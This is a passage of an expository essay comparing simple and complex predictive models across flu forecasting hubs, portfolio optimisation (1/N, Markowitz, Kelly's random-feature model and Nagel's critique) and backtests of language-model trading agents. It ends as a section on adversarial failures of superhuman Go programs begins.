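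In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues answer that adaptability is a property of a single model, while ecological rationality is about choosing the right model for a situation. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that simplicity explains the flu result.

Castle had also warned that the recency rule cannot keep up with exponential growth. If cases double every week, it always predicts half the true number. The reply therefore tests a family of rules that add some of the latest trend:

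*p*ₜ = *o*ₜ₋₁ + *a*(*o*ₜ₋₁ − *o*ₜ₋₂).

With *a* = 0 this is the original rule, and with *a* = 1 it assumes that last week's change will repeat in full. If the share was 2 per cent two weeks ago and 3 per cent last week, the rule predicts 3 per cent with *a* = 0 and 4 per cent with *a* = 1. The best value on data from 2004 to 2007 was 0.44, which would give 3.44 per cent. Over the Google test period, the average error stayed between 0.172 and 0.198 for every value of *a* from 0 to 1. So trends hardly matter for predicting US flu visits one week ahead, although an average over eight years is little evidence about the few weeks when flu was spreading fastest.

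The two sides also disagree about overfitting. Castle thinks strict selection can prevent it. If 10,000 irrelevant variables each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing a test, only one will pass on average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that Google's model still failed after 50 million search terms were cut to 45. Both points can be true, because strict selection removes coincidences but cannot remove a search term that tracked flu for years and then stopped when news coverage led healthy people to search for it.

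### In defence of big data

In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor agree that researchers should test complex models against simple rules, but think this comparison was too narrow to support general conclusions because it covered a single series. The rule had also been closer than Google in most weeks in each of ten US regions, though that is still one disease and one competing model. They also wanted forecasts to include a range of uncertainty, since a hospital planning its beds needs to know how bad next week could plausibly be.

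They mainly suggested training one model on many places at once. Flu spreads at different speeds in different regions, so the model could learn typical patterns of growth and decline with less risk of overfitting than one trained on a single region. They also recommended averaging the forecasts of several models, so that overestimates and underestimates partly cancel.

Katsikopoulos and colleagues agreed that models trained across many data sets were worth testing, but doubted that averaging would help with sudden shocks. Their own contest was what they call an *out-of-population* test, which uses data from a later period or another place instead of a random split of the same data. Such a test can include a shock like swine flu and is much harder to pass.

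### Forecasting hubs

Epidemic forecasting hubs, public platforms where research teams predict the same quantities on the same schedule before anyone knows the outcomes, now run out-of-population tests every week. The CDC has run a flu challenge, FluSight, nearly every year since 2013. Teams now predict hospital admissions in each state up to a few weeks ahead, and the organisers compare those predictions with a baseline that repeats last week's number.

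The hubs score predicted ranges as well as single-number predictions. If a team gives 900 to 1,100 admissions as its 50 per cent range, its score for that range is the width, 200, plus four times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An outcome of 1,200 would give a score of 200 + 4 × 100 = 600. The *weighted interval score* combines such scores over many ranges with the error of the middle prediction, and lower is better. A model's relative score is its score divided by the baseline's, so a model with a relative score below 1 beats last week's figure.

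Many flu forecasting models have failed to beat a baseline that repeats last week's figure. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) used a stricter standard and found that 12 of 39 models beat it in every jurisdiction. The FluSight ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts, beat the baseline in all three seasons and ranked second, fifth and seventh.

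The size of an ensemble's advantage over a naive forecast depends on the disease. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) gives average scores for flu admissions (lower is better) of 22.3 for a naive forecast, 19.6 for an ensemble and 30 for a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data. The ensemble was 12 per cent better than the naive forecast, and the spline was about a third worse. For COVID-19 admissions, the ensemble was 41 per cent better than the naive forecast.

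Complex models have not consistently ranked higher or lower than simple ones. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model was consistently best. Statistical models generally did better than machine learning models at predicting doctor visits, but not in the more recent seasons of hospital forecasts. One model adapted from AI image generation, described in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, ranked ninth of 17 in 2022–23 and, after its developers revised it, near the top in 2024–25.

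### Forecasting programs written by AI

Google returned to epidemic forecasting with Aygün and colleagues' (2025) *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, in which a language model wrote forecasting programs, scored them on recent data and kept modifying the promising ones. After the 2024–25 season ended, they tested the system on that season's COVID-19 admissions and reported an average score 11 per cent better than the CDC ensemble's.

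Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced almost all of this gain to revised data. The ensemble's forecasters had worked from the hospital counts available each week, while Google's system had the unfair advantage of counts that were corrected later. Where the latest count later changed by 1 per cent or less, the two were equally accurate. Where it changed by more than a quarter, Google's system was 31 per cent better.

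The next test did not have this flaw. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) submitted forecasts from an ensemble of AI-written models in real time throughout the 2025–26 season, and report the results in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. The forecasts matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. Bracher and Funk confirm that Google's entry topped the leaderboards for all three diseases, and Shamsi (2026) reports in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that it came first in the CDC's flu evaluation. The seventh-placed ensemble beat last week's figure, so Google's entry did too.

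Eleven years after Google Flu Trends closed, a far more complex Google system has done best at predicting flu. This counts against the unstable-world principle as a general guide to choosing between simple and complex models. Its defenders could reply that an ordinary flu season is stable, but unless they can measure stability in advance, the principle can be made to fit any result. Castle's account fits both outcomes better, because hub models receive new hospital counts every week. However, this is only one season, and Bracher and Funk caution that relative performance can fluctuate markedly over time.

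### Near the peak

Season-long rankings can hide how forecasts perform when an epidemic changes direction. In 2025–26, US flu admissions peaked in the last week of December. The CDC reports that its ensemble failed to anticipate either the late-December rise or the mid-January fall, even with its 95 per cent ranges. This failure does not make last week's figure a better guide in those weeks, because a forecast of no change misses every rise and fall. In the first five weeks of the 2024–25 season, the model in *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* beat both the baseline and one of FluSight's historically strongest models.

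An invented epidemic shows how the ranking of two forecasting rules can reverse at the peak. Suppose weekly admissions, in thousands, are 10, 20, 30, 40, 30 and 20, and both rules predict the last four weeks. The recency rule repeats last week's figure and is wrong by 10 every time. The trend rule adds the latest weekly change to last week's figure. It is right in three of the weeks, but just after the peak it predicts 50 instead of 30. Its error that week is twice the recency rule's, although its total error is half as large. A hospital deciding whether to open another ward at the peak would have been better off with last week's figure.

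## Investing: equal shares, optimised portfolios and very large models

Investors learn their results as quickly as flu forecasters do, but market returns contain far more noise than hospital counts. Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from these returns. In one study, dividing money equally did about as well as fourteen mathematical models. In another, a model with 12,000 adjustable weights and only twelve months of data seemed to identify when to hold shares.

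### Mean–variance optimisation and 1/N

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among risky assets for an investor who cares only about a portfolio's average return and its variance. His method is called *mean–variance optimisation*. Let **μ** be the list of expected returns above the safe interest rate, and let **Σ** be the table of covariances, which holds each asset's variance and how closely each pair of assets moves together. The investor picks the weights **w** that maximise

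**w**ᵀ**μ** − (γ/2) **w**ᵀ**Σw**,

where γ is her aversion to risk. The solution is

**w** = (1/γ) **Σ**⁻¹**μ**.

An investor who knew **μ** and **Σ** would be in one of Savage's small worlds, and no other portfolio could beat this one by her own standard. Real investors have to estimate both from past returns.

The *1/N rule* puts an equal share into each of *N* assets and requires no estimates. With 25 assets, each gets 4 per cent. Optimising the same portfolio requires estimating 25 expected returns, 25 variances and 25 × 24/2 = 300 covariances, which is 350 estimates in all. With 50 assets, the total rises to 1,325.

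Expected returns are especially hard to estimate. If an asset's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 per cent, its ten-year average has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 percentage points. An asset with a true expected return of 8 per cent could easily average 2 or 14 per cent over a decade.

A much smaller error can be ruinous, as DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) show in *1/N*. In their example, two assets each have a true expected return of 8 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99. The best split is half and half. Now an investor estimates the first return at 9 per cent. Because the variances are equal, each weight is proportional to the asset's own estimated return minus the correlation times the other's:

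- first asset: 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08
- second asset: 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91

The weights, scaled to add up to 100 per cent, are 635 and −535 per cent. To buy the first asset, the investor would borrow and sell an amount of the second worth more than five times her wealth. If the correlation were 0.5, the same mistake would give her harmless weights of 59 and 41 per cent.

### Fourteen models against equal shares

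DeMiguel and colleagues published the final version of their study in 2009, and it became one of the best-known results in favour of simple rules. They compared 1/N with fourteen optimisation models on seven sets of monthly returns. Some of the models were designed to limit estimation error, for instance by pulling the estimates towards a common value or by forbidding *short sales*, which are bets against an asset. The comparison was out of sample and used three measures:

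- the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return above the safe rate divided by its standard deviation;
- the *certainty-equivalent return*, the risk-free return that the investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio;
- turnover, or how much trading the strategy requires.

None of the fourteen models was consistently better than 1/N. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with figures typical of US shares, Markowitz's original method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50 before its certainty-equivalent return overtook that of 1/N. Investors normally use five or ten years of data. In simulations, optimisation did best with a long history, few assets and a large gap between the Sharpe ratio of 1/N and that of the best possible portfolio.

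The finding is more limited than the story people often tell, in which 1/N beat Nobel-winning mathematics that would need 500 years of data to catch up. No model was consistently better than 1/N, but that does not imply the reverse. Of the fourteen models, the one that minimised variance, ignored expected returns and forbade short sales had the best Sharpe ratios. Its lead over 1/N was not statistically significant in any data set, but with returns this noisy, a real advantage could easily go undetected. The 500-year figure applies to Markowitz's original method with 50 assets and one set of assumptions about the market, although the improved models also needed very long histories. DeMiguel and colleagues proposed 1/N as a benchmark and said they were not recommending it as a strategy.

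The choice of data may have helped 1/N. Three of the seven data sets were variants of the same collection of portfolios, so the seven tests were not independent. Most of the assets were themselves portfolios, such as whole industries or national share indexes, so dividing money equally among them spread it across many companies. Equal shares could do worse with individual companies, or with a mixture of shares and bonds whose risks differ greatly.

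Kritzman, Page and Turkington argued in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010) that equal shares had looked good because the expected returns used to build the optimised portfolios were estimated from short, recent samples. When they used longer histories, or even crude but plausible assumptions about returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares. Gelmini and Uberti revisited the original comparison in 2024 and concluded that equal shares remain a challenging benchmark.

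The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues themselves found that errors in expected returns did much more damage than errors in covariances, and their best-performing model left expected returns out. Because that model still used data on how assets move together, it lies between 1/N and full optimisation, much as the best priors in the tests by Parpart and colleagues lay between simple rules and ordinary regression. The evidence supports distrusting short-run averages of returns rather than optimisation in general.

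### Twelve thousand features and twelve months

DeMiguel and colleagues had found 350 estimates too many for ten years of data, but Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, recommended using more parameters than observations. Their task was different. Each month they predicted the US stock market's return for the next month and used the prediction to decide how much to invest.

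They started from 15 predictors, including dividend yields, inflation, interest rates and the market's latest return. From these they made thousands of *random features*. To make one, a computer draws 15 random numbers, multiplies each predictor by one of them, adds up the results and takes the sine of the total:

*S*ᵢ = sin(**ω**ᵢᵀ**G**),

where **G** holds the predictors and **ω**ᵢ the random numbers. The computer can make as many features as the researchers want. Ridge regression, the method that penalises large weights, then predicts the market's return from the features. Kelly and colleagues used up to 12,000 features and fitted the model afresh every month to the previous twelve months of data. The size of the forecast set the size of the investment, and a negative forecast meant betting against the market.

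Overfitting is worst when the number of features is close to the number of observations, so a model with a thousand features per observation can overfit less than one with far fewer. When the two numbers are close, only one set of weights fits the past exactly, and those weights tend to be very large. With many more features, many sets of weights fit exactly, and the method picks the set with the smallest weights. Adding features gives it more sets to choose from, so the weights shrink and the variance of the forecasts falls again. Statisticians call this second fall in error *double descent*.

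In the slides for *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) recommends using "the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features. He reports that on data from 1926 to 2020 the most complex model had a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.4. Much of its return was *alpha*, meaning return not explained by exposure to the market, and the alpha was statistically significant (*t* = 2.9). Kelly also works for the investment firm AQR. By August 2025 the claim had set off a dispute among professional traders as well as academics, according to Bloomberg Law's *AQR's 'Hard to Believe' Study Spurs Clash Over AI Use for Quants* (2025).

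### Nagel's diagnosis

The economist Stefan Nagel doubted that anyone could learn so much from twelve months of returns. Most of the 15 predictors barely move in a year, and the returns are extremely noisy. In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) traced what the model does with its data when it has no explicit penalty on large weights:

1. When a regression has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns it was trained on. Here that means *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*r*₁₂, where *r*₁ is the latest month's return and *r*₁₂ the oldest.
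2. The weights depend on how similar the predictors were in each past month to the predictors now. With thousands of random features, the similarity of two months is approximately exp(−2*d*²), where *d* is the distance between their 15 original predictors. The 12,000 features therefore do little more than compare two short lists of numbers.
3. The predictors change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. Recent returns get the largest weights, and the forecast is high when the market has recently risen. This is a *momentum* strategy.
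4. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months look dissimilar, so all the weights shrink and the model invests less.

As an example of the third and fourth steps, suppose that in a calm year last month's predictors are at a distance of 0.3 from today's, and those of six months ago are at 0.9. Their similarities to today's are then 0.84 and 0.20. In a turbulent year with both distances doubled, the similarities fall to 0.49 and 0.002. The final weights also adjust for how similar the past months are to one another, but the general pattern is the same.

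The method itself is sound. Given many decades of data, it would find distant periods when conditions resembled the present and average the returns that followed, but with only twelve months of data it can use only the recent past.

Nagel then built a crude imitation of the model. The imitation averages the past twelve returns, with weights falling steadily from 12/78 for the latest to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. It took similar positions to the complex model and earned a higher *information ratio*, which is alpha divided by its variability. Once Nagel accounted for the imitation's returns, the complex model's alpha fell by about two thirds and was no longer significant.

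This left open whether the model had discovered momentum in the data or would have followed it anyway. To find out, Nagel added random monthly shocks to the real returns, each followed by a partial reversal. A shock of +10 per cent, for example, lowered the return in each of the next two months by 2 percentage points. A model that learned from returns should have stopped following momentum, but the complex model kept building the same strategy and lost money relative to the market.

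In another test he kept the real returns but randomly flipped the direction of each predictor's monthly surprises. This destroyed most of the predictors' information about future returns but preserved how slowly and erratically they moved. The complex model did almost as well as before.

| Information ratio | Complex model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Returns altered to reverse | −0.19 | −0.43 |
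| Predictors scrambled | 0.23 | 0.39 |

The complex model's loss on the altered returns is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (*t* = −1.8). But Nagel's argument does not depend on the size of that loss, because the four steps already explain why the model would buy after rises in either market.

Nagel also calculated how well such a model could do if returns really depended on 12,000 features and the model had exactly the right form. With twelve monthly observations, it could reach a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.02. Even if returns contained no noise, the ratio would be only about 0.10, far below what Kelly and colleagues had found. The calculation spreads predictive power evenly over unrelated features, which makes learning harder than if a few patterns carried most of the signal. Still, the low ratios make it implausible that the reported success came from learning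 from twelve months of data.

### The reply and later evidence

Kelly and Malamud replied to the criticisms in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, posted in July 2025 and revised that November. They maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or empirical findings. They distinguish a model's *nominal complexity*, its number of parameters, from its *effective complexity*, and add new results on combining many models.

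The July version answered Nagel in more detail, and Yang (2025) summarises the exchange in *Virtue of Complexity*, a set of lecture slides from Seoul National University. Kelly and Malamud made three points:

- They replaced the predictors with artificial ones that changed just as slowly but had no connection to returns, and the model's skill disappeared.
- If someone changes the returns and leaves the predictors alone, the model naturally fails to find a link between them.
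- Nagel's imitation is a distillation of the complex model, made by someone who had already seen what the model did.

Nagel's August version responds to the first point. The artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the model could no longer reduce its investments in turbulent periods, which by his explanation should have hurt its performance. His own scrambled predictors kept the changes in volatility, and the model's performance persisted. His test is therefore the more informative of the two, although he concedes that volatility might carry some real information about future returns.

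On the second point, the market's latest return was one of the predictors, so the model did have information about reversals. Also, if the model had found no pattern, we would expect results near zero, but it bet in the wrong direction. The third point has some merit. An investor in 1930 might not have thought of Nagel's formula, and it is unfair to count a rule extracted from a complex model as a success for simplicity. But this concerns who discovered the rule, and does not show that the model would have stopped using it in a market where the rule failed.

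A later study, *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), avoids the complaint about hindsight by using a much older benchmark, the average of the past twelve months' returns. It gives the complex model an intercept, a constant that lets the model predict the average return when the features are useless. Kelly and colleagues had left this out. With the intercept and their preferred penalty, the model's trading results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the twelve-month average.

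When Guo and colleagues used the data to set the penalty, the 12,000-feature model typically behaved as if it had about two and a half free parameters. By this measure, a very large model can be one of the simplest of those compared. In nearly half of all months, this method selected the heaviest penalty available, which turns the forecast into the plain average.

The average timed the market well from 1931 to 1974 but showed no significant skill from 1975 to 2020, and the same was true of the complex model. In the later period, both had a Sharpe ratio of about 0.35, compared with 0.56 for holding the market. Guo and colleagues also gave the model predictors from other, randomly chosen periods, and about two thirds of these versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the one with correctly dated predictors.

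The plain average explains the original model, which has no intercept, less completely. The correlation is only about 0.5, and the alpha left after accounting for the average is close to significant (*t* = 1.8). Nagel's formula, which includes volatility, fits this version better. According to both critiques, the model extracted little information from the predictors, although they differ on the exact rule it follows.

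Complex models may still be useful elsewhere in finance. Nagel points to models that compare thousands of individual companies, which gave better results with 360 months of data than with 12, as one would expect if they were learning. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, found that portfolios based on random features earned more than a strategy of betting on short-term reversals if the penalty was strong enough. The required penalty rises as the signal weakens. If the signal weakens after training, extra features make the damage worse, so an investor who expects the market to change should set a stronger penalty in advance.

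*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) describes a drawback of collecting more history. A complex model needs a long history, but a long history includes periods when the market worked differently. A simple model fitted to a short, recent period can therefore predict returns better when conditions are most volatile. The paper proposes choosing the model and the length of the history together, based on recent results. The same problem affects the 3,000 months of returns that Markowitz's method would need, because nobody has 250 years of returns from a market that stayed the same.

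### When a record reflects a lucky match

A momentum rule shows how a record can depend on the match between a fixed habit and one environment. Suppose an investor always puts money into the market in proportion to last month's return, and that returns average zero. Her expected profit each month is proportional to

*ρσ*²,

where *σ*² is the variance of returns and *ρ* is the correlation between one month's return and the next. If *ρ* is 0.1 she makes money, and if it is −0.1 she loses money at the same rate. She follows the same rule with the same discipline in both markets. Anyone who saw only the first would credit her with skill.

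An out-of-sample test does not protect against this mistake. Kelly and colleagues scored every forecast on a month that the model had not seen, over ninety years. But all those months came from one market history, and the strategy's best months came before 1975. The score accurately measured what the strategy would have earned but gave little indication of why. The same caution applies to 1/N, which learns nothing from data either. Its good results came from collections of fairly similar, already diversified assets, where treating every asset alike is reasonable.

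Nagel could analyse the model's workings because he had its formula, but his test on altered returns does not require one. An overseer can give an opaque adviser a history in which a familiar relationship is reversed and see whether its advice changes. This would also work for trading agents built on language models. For the reservoir, the manager could simulate several years in which the upstream dam holds back heavy rain and releases it days later. If the system is retrained on that history and still predicts a surge on the day of the storm, its ten good years depended partly on the river having no dam.

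## Language-model trading agents in rising and falling markets

Nagel's doubts about the 12,000-feature model apply equally to investors who hand their portfolios to a language model. A language-model trading agent is a program that puts prices and news into a prompt, asks the model for orders, and sends them to a broker or a simulator. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tests an agent that makes decisions after every fifth trading day. The prompt lists the agent's cash and holdings, some measures of the overall market, and the recent returns, technical indicators and latest headlines for each of 56 large US companies. The model replies with a list of purchases and sales, each with a short reason. The simulator executes these trades at the next day's opening prices and deducts trading costs.

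### What one return can hide

Developers usually judge these agents with a *backtest*, which replays past prices and adds up what the agent would have earned. Wang describes four ways to get a good result without skill:

- The agent sees news too early. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 16:05 counts as known at the 16:00 close. Wang tried a rule that buys after good earnings news and bets against a company after bad news. It earned 0.32 per cent per trade with headlines matched by date, but lost 0.07 per cent when it had to wait for the next opening after publication.
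- The model remembers the test period from its training text. Without any data, GPT-5.6 Luna could say whether individual stocks had risen or fallen over 20-day stretches of 2022, and was right 75 per cent of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have scored 53 per cent.
- The whole market rises, or the list of stocks is favourable. Equal shares in the 56 companies (the 1/N rule) gained 40 per cent in 2020, against 17 per cent for a fund tracking the S&P 500 index, because Wang chose companies that are large today.
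- The agent is lucky. Language models sample their answers, so the same agent can trade differently on the same days. Two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart.

### Two decades instead of six months

Early claims that language-model trading agents beat the market mostly came from tests on a handful of stocks over less than a year. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) retested two of these agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on US shares from 2004 to 2024. The tests covered more than 100 companies. Their testing framework, FINSABER, picks stocks each year from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including ones that later disappeared from the market. The agents then decide every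 day whether to buy, sell or hold each stock.

The earlier advantages shrank or vanished. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. On stocks that had recently risen strongly, FinAgent earned 14 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent for buying and holding, but it took so much more risk that its Sharpe ratio was lower, at 0.10 against 0.38. Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha.

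Li and colleagues also show how easily the results of the short tests changed. FinMem's developers had reported a 23 per cent gain on Microsoft shares over six months, but a later paper that tested it for two months longer found a 22 per cent loss. The extra months may not explain the whole difference, because when Li and colleagues reran FinMem on the original six months, it gained 13 per cent with one version of GPT-4o and lost 7 per cent with a smaller one.

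They then classified years as rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20 per cent and falling if it lost at least 20 per cent.

| Sharpe ratio | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones. The evidence for excessive caution is stronger. Only 2008 clearly counts as a falling year in those two decades, so the evidence for excessive boldness comes largely from one crash.

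Negative Sharpe ratios are also hard to interpret. An investor who earns 10 percentage points less than the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 25 per cent, has a ratio of −0.4. One who earns only 6 points less, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, has a worse ratio of −0.6 despite the smaller shortfall. FinMem's trading of Deere, the tractor maker, is more direct evidence of boldness. At its worst in 2008, FinMem had lost nearly 75 per cent from its peak, while the index had lost about 50 per cent. But a single company's shares can easily fall further than the index, regardless of who is trading them.

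### Exposure and alpha

FinMem and FinAgent ran on models that are now old. Wang tested six newer ones, from a small Llama model to mid-size commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. They completed 91 runs in three markets: the rally of 2026, the slow fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. In about half the runs, Wang hid the company names and dates.

To separate stock picking from the effects of the market, Wang fitted a regression to each run's daily returns:

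*r* = α + *b*₁ · market + *b*₂ · size + *b*₃ · growth + *b*₄ · momentum + error.

Here *r* is the return above the safe rate. The four *factors* are the returns from holding the whole market and from favouring small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Each *b* is an *exposure*, which measures how strongly the portfolio moved with its factor. Traders call the market exposure *beta*. *Alpha* is the remaining return, which might reflect skill.

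Suppose an agent keeps half its money in an index fund and half in safe government bills. Its market exposure is 0.5 and its alpha is zero. If the market falls by 20 per cent, the agent loses about 10 per cent, so it beats the market by about 10 points without having made any good choices.

In 2022, the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6 per cent. All six models lost less on average, but they had only 44 per cent of their money in stocks. In the 2026 rally they still had only 57 per cent in stocks, and all six trailed the fund.

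None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a year of returns is so noisy that an agent would need an alpha of about 14 per cent a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.7 to 0.1, so the agents as a group probably had little skill, if any.

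In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78 per cent of the return. This share is calculated from absolute values, so if exposures added 7 points and alpha subtracted 2, the exposures' share would be 7/9, or 78 per cent.

Wang also tested the individual trades by replacing the stock in each purchase or sale with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeating this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill would average the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the agents landed at the 54th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, while chance would put four or five in each group. The random stocks came from the same list of successful companies, so the list gave the agents no advantage in this comparison.

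The agents' stated reasons were a poor guide to what helped them. The five models that traded regularly all favoured companies with good news, and in ordinary runs they gave news as the reason for 29 per cent of decisions. Wang then tested two of the models with headlines removed or swapped with those of other companies. Average returns changed by −0.3 and −2.2 percentage points, both within the margin of error, although a benefit of a few points would have been hard to detect. Like Nagel's test on altered returns, this test needs no access to the model's workings.

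### A trend rule and a cash rule

Wang compared the agents with five textbook trading rules under the same costs and limits. One was a *trend-following* rule, which buys a stock when its recent average price rises above its longer-run average and sells when the recent average falls below the longer-run one.

| Return over the period (%) | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
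| S&P 500 fund | 12.1 | −18.6 | 17.2 |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0 | −5.9 | 67.4 |
| Other four rules | −6.5 to 4.9 | −16.3 to −4.2 | 2.2 to 27.6 |
| Six models, average of each | −0.6 to 8.1 | −8.4 to 1.4 | 0.9 to 25.4 |

The trend rule made more money than every agent in 2026 and 2020, but in 2022 five of the six models beat it on average. The other four rules were no simpler than the trend rule, and in 2026 four of the models beat all of them. An investor would therefore have had to pick the right simple rule in advance. The trend rule probably also benefited from the list of stocks, since holding on to winners works especially well among companies that stayed large.

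The agents did follow instructions reliably. In a smaller study with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least half its money in cash, and the share it held in stocks fell by about 50 percentage points. Compared with runs without the instruction, its return was 24.3 points higher in 2022 and 24.8 points lower in 2020. The average difference across all three markets was 0.1 points. Similarly, a reservoir adviser told to keep the water low would look like an expert on floods in a wet year but leave the town short of water in a dry one.

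A more flexible instruction was to hold 30 per cent cash only when the market looked uncertain or risky. It cut the share in stocks by 30 points and reduced the largest losses, but it did not measurably change returns. Wang also tested a set of four risk rules, which raised returns by an average of 7.3 points in a pilot with three models but lowered them by 7.5 points in a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Luna alone. Neither result was statistically significant, but someone who had seen only the pilot could easily have adopted the rules as an improvement.

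The benefit of holding cash depends on timing. In the 2020 crash, the agents had 69 per cent of their money in stocks at the market's peak and 14 per cent at its lowest point. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had raised that share to only 42 per cent.

### Stronger models

Some stronger models have beaten the market. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, Chinese share prices from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. Holding the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies would have gained 37 per cent. Five of the models did better:

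- Qwen3.6-Plus gained 85 per cent
- GPT-5.5 and Doubao-Seed-2.0 each gained 61 per cent
- Claude Opus 4.7 gained 59 per cent
- MiniMax-M2.7 gained 56 per cent

The best of 18 conventional machine-learning models gained 87 per cent, slightly more than Qwen3.6-Plus, and had a higher Sharpe ratio (2.0 against 1.1).

Zhu and colleagues split these returns into market, style and stock selection. Stock selection reduced the returns of nine of the ten models. It lowered GPT-5.5's return by about 15 percentage points and raised Claude Opus 4.7's by 0.2. All ten models gained between 12 and 29 points from style, and they tended to favour volatile stocks that had recently moved.

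Choosing a style can itself be a skill. An agent that favoured volatile stocks at the right times would be valuable even if it picked among them at random, and an analysis that removes the effect of style would not measure that value. But an agent can show this skill only by changing its style successfully as conditions change. A single period in which the index gained 37 per cent is weak evidence of that, and Wang's agents changed their exposure badly in 2020.

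Another test of strong models, *Frontier Financial Judgement* (2026), measures whether agents can identify what might move a stock. GPT-5.5 got every label right in 52 per cent of 82 cases, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 51 per cent. These scores measure accuracy, and an accurate agent can still fail to make a profit. Wang's agents preferred earnings news, which does move prices, but most of the movement was over before they could trade.

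A few smaller models have shown signs of an edge in a narrower task. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested whether models could choose which stocks to buy after a drop in price. In one set-up, GPT-5.6 Luna had a significant alpha when it saw the companies' names (*t* = 2.2) but not when they were hidden (*t* = 1.2), as one would expect if it relied on memory. Hiding the names did not remove Claude Haiku 4.5's apparent edge (*t* of about 2 either way). But with 16 combinations of model and set-up, a few borderline results could be due to chance.

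### Live trading

In a live test, a language model cannot have memorised the test period, because nobody has written about it yet. But live tests run in real time, so they tend to be short. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran agents for two months on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies. Their best agent on Tesla shares had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio than buying and holding (6.5 against 6.0) but a lower return (41 per cent against 47). They found that the agent's design mattered more than the choice of language model.

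*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models trade for 50 days both in US stocks and on Polymarket, where people bet on events such as elections and ceasefires. GPT-4.1 had the highest return in stocks, at 6 per cent, but lost 34 per cent on Polymarket. Across the models, the correlation between Sharpe ratios in the two markets was close to zero. This gives an investor no reason to trust a model's stock-market record on Polymarket, though trading skill may still transfer, because 50 days of noisy returns would weaken any correlation.

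## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weaker players

A Go program should have as strong a claim as any to be called superhuman without qualification, because the rules of Go settle every result and there is none of the noise that makes trading records hard to interpret. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) quotes Lee as calling such programs an "entity that cannot be defeated".

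The rules fix the board, the legal moves and the scoring, but not the opponent. Suppose *w*(*o*) is a program's chance of beating opponent *o*, and *d*(*o*) is the share of its games that it plays against that opponent. Then

average-case performance = Σ *d*(*o*) · *w*(*o*), summed over all opponents

worst-case performance = the lowest *w*(*o*) for any opponent.

A program can win nearly all its games against the world's best players and still have a very poor worst case if an opponent nobody has tried would beat it.

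### An opponent trained against one program

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. The network learned by *self-play*, training on games the program played against itself. Developers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

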